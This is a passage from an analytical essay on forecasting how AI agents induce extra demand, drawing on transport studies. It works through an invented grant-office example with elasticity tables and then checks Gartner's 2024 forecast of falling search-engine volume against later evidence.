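2. Project a baseline without agents, and let it respond to cost. Goodwin points out that a fixed-demand baseline exaggerates how bad congestion would get without a road. Background growth also needs a wide range, since British traffic grew less than the lowest figure in six official forecasts made since 1989.
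3. Estimate what agents displace, by asking people what they did before. On the Rome–Naples railway, interviews found new trips even though a recession had cut total travel.
4. Apply a range of elasticities. Simulations that held taxi demand fixed promised New York a much smaller fleet, but in San Francisco ride-hailing added traffic.
5. Separate new users from heavier use. Amedi attributed about three-quarters of the driving that new roads brought to Israeli towns and cities to extra cars.
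6. Add the responses of competitors and institutions. The Channel Tunnel won its forecast share of traffic only through a price war with the ferries, which cut its revenue.
7. Give each figure a date and a range. On widened Californian highways, the elasticity of traffic to capacity roughly doubled between the first four years and the sixteenth.
8. Archive the forecast with its baseline and assumptions. National Highways could not check the time savings on part of the M1 because it had no forecast of journey times beyond 2015.
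9. Compare the outcome with an updated baseline. British evaluators who compared traffic counts with old forecasts missed induced traffic that critics found by looking at similar roads.

Planners sometimes skip most of this for small schemes, arguing that the induced traffic would be too small to matter. Goodwin warns that this shortcut can bias the results. A company selling an agent that fills in one kind of form could make the same argument, but if a hundred such companies have customers writing to the same office, the combined effect could be large.

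### Ten thousand applications

Take an invented office that awards small research grants. It receives 10,000 applications a year, each of which takes 5 hours to write and 1 hour to review, so applicants and reviewers together spend 60,000 hours. Agents then cut the writing time by 90 per cent, to half an hour. If the elasticity of applications to writing time is constant,

applications = 10,000 × (0.5 ÷ 5)ᵉ,

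where e is the elasticity, a negative number. Each application now takes 1.5 hours in all.

| Elasticity to writing time | Applications | Hours writing | Hours reviewing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 0 (fixed volume) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| −0.2 | 15,800 | 7,900 | 15,800 | 23,800 |
| −0.5 | 31,600 | 15,800 | 31,600 | 47,400 |
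| −1 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |

(Figures are rounded to the nearest hundred.) The saving disappears when applications reach 40,000, which happens at an elasticity of about −0.6. The reviewers get none of this saving. Their work grows at any elasticity other than zero, and at −0.5 it triples even though there is still a saving overall.

The job-post trial implied an elasticity of about −0.3, which would give this office 20,000 applications and a total of 29,900 hours. But employers in that trial saved 44 per cent of their writing time, not 90. The formula assumes that applicants respond as strongly to a cut from one hour to half an hour as to a cut from five hours to two and a half. It is just as reasonable to assume that each hour saved adds the same number of applications, or that it raises applications by the same percentage. With a starting elasticity of −0.5, all three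 assumptions give an increase of between 5.0 and 5.4 per cent in applications for a 10 per cent cut in writing time, but their results differ widely for a 90 per cent cut.

| Assumption, starting from an elasticity of −0.5 | Applications | Total hours | Starting elasticity at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hour saved adds the same number | 14,500 | 21,800 | −3.3 |
| Each hour saved adds the same percentage | 15,700 | 23,500 | −1.5 |
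| Constant elasticity | 31,600 | 47,400 | −0.6 |

Even with a perfect measurement of the response to a small change, a forecaster would not know which row to use. Constant elasticity also fails as the writing time approaches zero, because the predicted number of applications grows without limit. An office has a limited number of eligible people and application rounds, so the forecast should cap the number of applications accordingly.

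The forecast also depends on whether the elasticity refers to writing time or to the total time spent applying. Suppose applicants spend another five hours collecting documents and attending an interview, which the agent cannot do for them. The total time then falls from 10 hours to 5.5. With an elasticity of −1 with respect to total time, the office gets about 18,200 applications instead of the 100,000 in the first table.

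### What the simple version leaves out

The office's budget has not grown. If it makes 2,000 grants a year, an applicant's chance falls from 20 per cent with 10,000 applications to about 6 per cent with 31,600, which should put some people off, much as congestion deters drivers. We can add this by letting people respond to the hours of writing per grant won. That figure was 25 before agents, and afterwards it is

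0.5 × applications ÷ 2,000.

With an elasticity of −0.5, the number of applications and the hours per grant are consistent with each other at about 21,500 applications, and total work is 32,300 hours instead of 47,400. With an elasticity of −1, the total is 47,400 hours, which is still a saving. The saving disappears at about −1.5.

Worse odds could also lead people to apply more. A researcher who needs one grant a year and sees the chance of success halve may send ten applications instead of five, especially if an agent writes them. Drivers have no such reason to make more trips when a road fills up. The forecaster would have to ask applicants whether worse odds would make them apply more or less.

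The time needed to review each application will change as well. If reviewers use AI and need only 12 minutes for each of the 31,600 applications, they spend 6,300 hours, less than before agents arrived. If applications become longer and more plausible, like the later vulnerability reports sent to curl, and each takes two hours to review, total work rises to 79,000 hours. So even with the same elasticity, whether the forecast shows agents saving work depends on the assumed reviewing time.

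If an office cannot hire reviewers to keep up with applications, its backlog grows every year. With 10,000 hours of reviewing a year and 31,600 applications that take an hour each, it leaves 21,600 unread in the first year. After three years the backlog is more than six years' work. A traffic model can treat each day separately because road congestion usually clears by the evening, but a forecast for this office has to add each year's unread applications to the next year's workload.

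Total hours do not measure welfare either. An induced car trip benefits the person who makes it, but extra applications for a fixed number of grants mostly change who wins. They benefit research only if the office ends up choosing better projects.

### The office after five years

Suppose applications would have grown by 3 per cent a year without agents, to a baseline of 11,600 in the fifth year. In the first year, a fifth of applicants have agents, and their elasticity is −0.2 because they have had little time to find new uses for them. The office receives about 11,500 applications, which it could easily attribute to a good year. By the fifth year, everyone has an agent. The office receives 36,700 applications if the elasticity is −0.5, and between 18,400 and 115,900 if it ranges from −0.2 to −1.

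That range is far too wide to determine how many reviewers to hire. But it shows that the current staff will be too small in every case, and that a rule that works at any volume, such as a cap, is worth preparing early.

The right rule depends on whether the same people are applying more often or more people are applying. Suppose the original 10,000 applications came from 5,000 people who applied twice each. Applications might rise to 31,600 because those people now apply about six times each, or because 15,800 people apply twice each. A limit of two per person would bring the total back to 10,000 in the first case and have no effect in the second. How much of the increase comes from each source is harder to forecast than the total. Goodwin observes that researchers have had much more success measuring the overall change in traffic than dividing it among its causes.

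Displacement needs separate data too. If paid consultants used to write 2,000 of the applications and three-quarters of their clients switch to agents, the consultants lose 1,500 applications' worth of work, which the office's records don't show. If 5,000 of the new applications would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring fund, this office still has to read them all, but the total increase across both funds is 5,000 smaller than its own count suggests.

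Suppose that in the fifth year the office counts 33,200 applications, about 10 per cent below its central forecast. At similar offices that did not accept agent-written applications, the number grew by only 5 per cent over the five years, so the updated baseline is 10,500. The office received 3.16 times that many, which matches an elasticity of −0.5. The whole error therefore came from overestimating background growth. If the office instead concluded that people responded to agents less than expected, and moved its elasticity closer to zero, its next forecast would be worse.

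Finding those similar offices is the hard part. The studies of American courts had no such comparison group. A funder with several regional offices could create one by accepting agent-written applications in some regions a year before others, ideally choosing the regions at random. It would need to stop applicants from switching to the regions that went first, or the comparison would count their applications twice.

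### How far agents resemble travel

A driver has to be in the car, so the time people will spend travelling, perhaps 75 minutes a day, limits how far they go. An AI agent can work without its user present, and Shahidi and colleagues argue that it is limited by computing power rather than time. They imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027, which few people would do, while conducting many other negotiations.

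The user still has to give instructions and check the result, but the time this takes may shrink too. If the half hour per application in the invented office fell to three minutes, an elasticity of −0.5 would produce 100,000 applications instead of 31,600, and total work would exceed its original level. At that point the agent's fee may matter more than the user's time. Shahidi and colleagues think that fees could rise with the stakes if more computing gives a better result, or that advertising could pay for agents and make them free to use. A forecaster would then need an elasticity with respect to the fee, but the job-post trial measured only a response to time.

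Transport has one close precedent, the Sacramento chauffeur trial, in which trips with no household member in the car made up more than half of the extra driving.

Agents' costs also fall further and faster than those of travel. Italy's high-speed trains cut journey times by 20 to 40 per cent after years of construction, and times then stayed much the same while travellers adjusted. A new AI model can bring a comparable cut within months, and the next one arrives before people have finished responding. The data then mix late responses to one cut with early responses to the next, so it is hard to tell whether an elasticity is short-run or long-run. Agents also gain new abilities. A widened road serves the same purpose as before, but an agent that drafts applications this year might run the experiments next year, and an activity nobody could buy before has no earlier cost from which to calculate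 a percentage change.

Drivers affect each other through congestion, but their habits differ enough that their mistakes partly cancel out. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake, as the agents did in the two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. They recommend treating any message to such agents as an intervention, which would include a published forecast. If the grant office warned that its March round would be crowded, thousands of agents might move their users' applications to the June round and crowd that one. A forecast of motorway traffic in 2035 is unlikely to affect drivers this way.

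Finally, agents have no equivalent of odometer readings, which measure how far each car travels. AI companies hold the logs of agent activity, as Uber held its trip records, and a task that runs on several companies' models may not appear in full in any one company's logs. The best substitute is to count what institutions receive. Courts record filings and Deezer records uploads, whether a person or an AI produced them. This works only for activities that pass through an institution that keeps records, so it would miss, for example, agents that reorganise their users' private files.

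These differences are a good reason to think transport is a poor reference class for agents. Even within transport, results from one place or period are often a poor guide to another. Taiwan's rail forecasters may have gone wrong by relying on other countries' results, and the errors in British national road forecasts changed direction within a few years. If Japanese or French railways are an unreliable guide to a Taiwanese one, data on motorways are unlikely to show how much the number of grant applications will rise when agents make them easier to write.

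*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) shows the danger of applying rebound estimates from one technology to another. It estimates how AI would change energy use in different sectors. Because no AI-specific rebound estimates exist for these sectors, as the paper acknowledges, it uses figures from other technologies, including a long-run rebound of about 32 per cent for road transport and projections of up to 60 per cent more driving with autonomous services. The paper sensibly makes the ranges wide and presents them as scenarios, not probabilities. But it also cites Schaller's finding that ride-hailing increased vehicle miles by 50 to 150 per cent, and extends such estimates to commercial transport and freight by road, rail, water and air. Those percentages are relative to the driving that ride-hailing passengers would otherwise have caused, not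 to a whole city's traffic. Much of the increase also came from passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or walked, a source of growth that container shipping does not have.

The methods depend less on what has become easier to do. Comparing places that gained access at different times works for both trains and cover-letter tools, and the job-post trial used random assignment to study generative AI. The reply to the sceptic therefore holds for methods, but all these comparisons need people whom the technology has not yet reached, and such people are becoming scarce. Researchers could still compare different versions of a tool, prices or rules, but they would then be measuring the effect of one further change, not of agents as a whole.

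### Gartner's forecast for search engines

Few published forecasts of AI's indirect effects are specific enough to check. One is from the research company Gartner (2024), which predicted in February of that year that "traditional search engine volume" would drop 25 per cent by 2026 because of chatbots and other virtual agents.

Traditional search is hard to separate from AI use because Google now writes AI answers above its ordinary results and offers a conversational AI Mode. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet, describes people adopting the two as a single search experience. If someone asks Google a question and reads the AI answer, an analyst could count that as a traditional search or as a search lost to AI.

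Gartner's press release also gave no baseline, though clients could read a longer report. Suppose search volume was 100 in 2024 and would otherwise have grown to 110 by 2026. A 25 per cent drop could mean 75, measured from the 2024 level, or about 83, measured from the level expected in 2026. The release gave no range for the forecast and no figures for the period between the two dates. It described chatbots as "substitute answer engines" that replace queries, which assumes that people ask a fixed number of questions. It also did not allow for Google's response. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Google made its own search box answer like a chatbot when users took their questions to chatbots.

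The drop did not happen, by Google's own count. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying in October 2026 that AI was driving growth in search queries, and that the growth rate was the highest in five years. Other measures are less clear. PPC Land's *traditional search holds steady while query language evolves* reports that searches per Google user on American desktop computers fell by nearly 20 per cent in a year. PPC Land later reported a recovery, from 95.3 searches a month in December to 102.5 in March 2026, although searches usually dip at the end of the year. Searches per desktop user can also fall while total searches grow, if more people search or if they search more on their phones.

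Neither Google's growth nor the desktop figures show how much people would have searched without chatbots. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to showing this, using browsing records from American households between October 2024 and July 2025. It compares 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that began later. The new users made about 25 per cent more conventional searches in the first four weeks, then 16 per cent fewer over the next four months, and 39 per cent fewer in weeks 20 to 30. Anyone who had measured the effect after only one month would have concluded that chatbots increase searching.

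The 39 per cent may not all be substitution, because households choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone looking for a job might take up ChatGPT and search heavily at the same time, then do less of both once hired. Shi and colleagues therefore studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, the company opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Among 945 households already using ChatGPT without an account, there was no detectable change in conventional searches relative to those of 429 households that used Google's Gemini. The margin of error was nearly four searches a week in either direction.

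Households that had searched less before the change did cut their searches, by 3.7 a week or 36 per cent. This estimate is hard to accept as it stands, because the same households added only about 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace about 34 searches. Once ChatGPT could look things up, it could also have replaced some searches in sessions the households would have had anyway, but chance or a difference between the two groups may also have contributed to the estimate.

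These results allow a rough test of Gartner's forecast that searches would fall by 25 per cent. If regular users cut their searches by 39 per cent, a fall that large would require people who make 64 per cent of all searches to become regular users. In the browsing records, ChatGPT reached at most about 8 per cent of active households in a month. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that chatbot users cut their searches by roughly 20 per cent. At that rate, total searches would have fallen by only about 20 per cent even if everyone had adopted a chatbot, which is less than Gartner forecast.

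In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. If each of those requests replaced one Google search, Google would otherwise have 120 searches for every 100 it has now, which makes its current volume 17 per cent lower than it would have been. The true reduction is smaller if people ask ChatGPT things they would never have typed into Google. It is larger if one conversation replaces several searches, or once we add other chatbots and the questions ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Gartner was wrong about the direction of Google's volume, but its forecast may have been closer on substitution than Google's growth suggests.

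Search volume was also a poor choice of outcome for website owners, who share a limited supply of visitors. Shi and colleagues found that 31.1 per cent of Google queries led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* cites a field experiment in which Google's own AI answers cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. At that rate, searches that show an AI answer would have to increase by 61 per cent to send websites the same number of visitors. The losses are also uneven. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which people who adopted chatbots visited the 500 largest sites about as often as before, while traffic to the smallest quarter of sites fell by 41.8 per cent.
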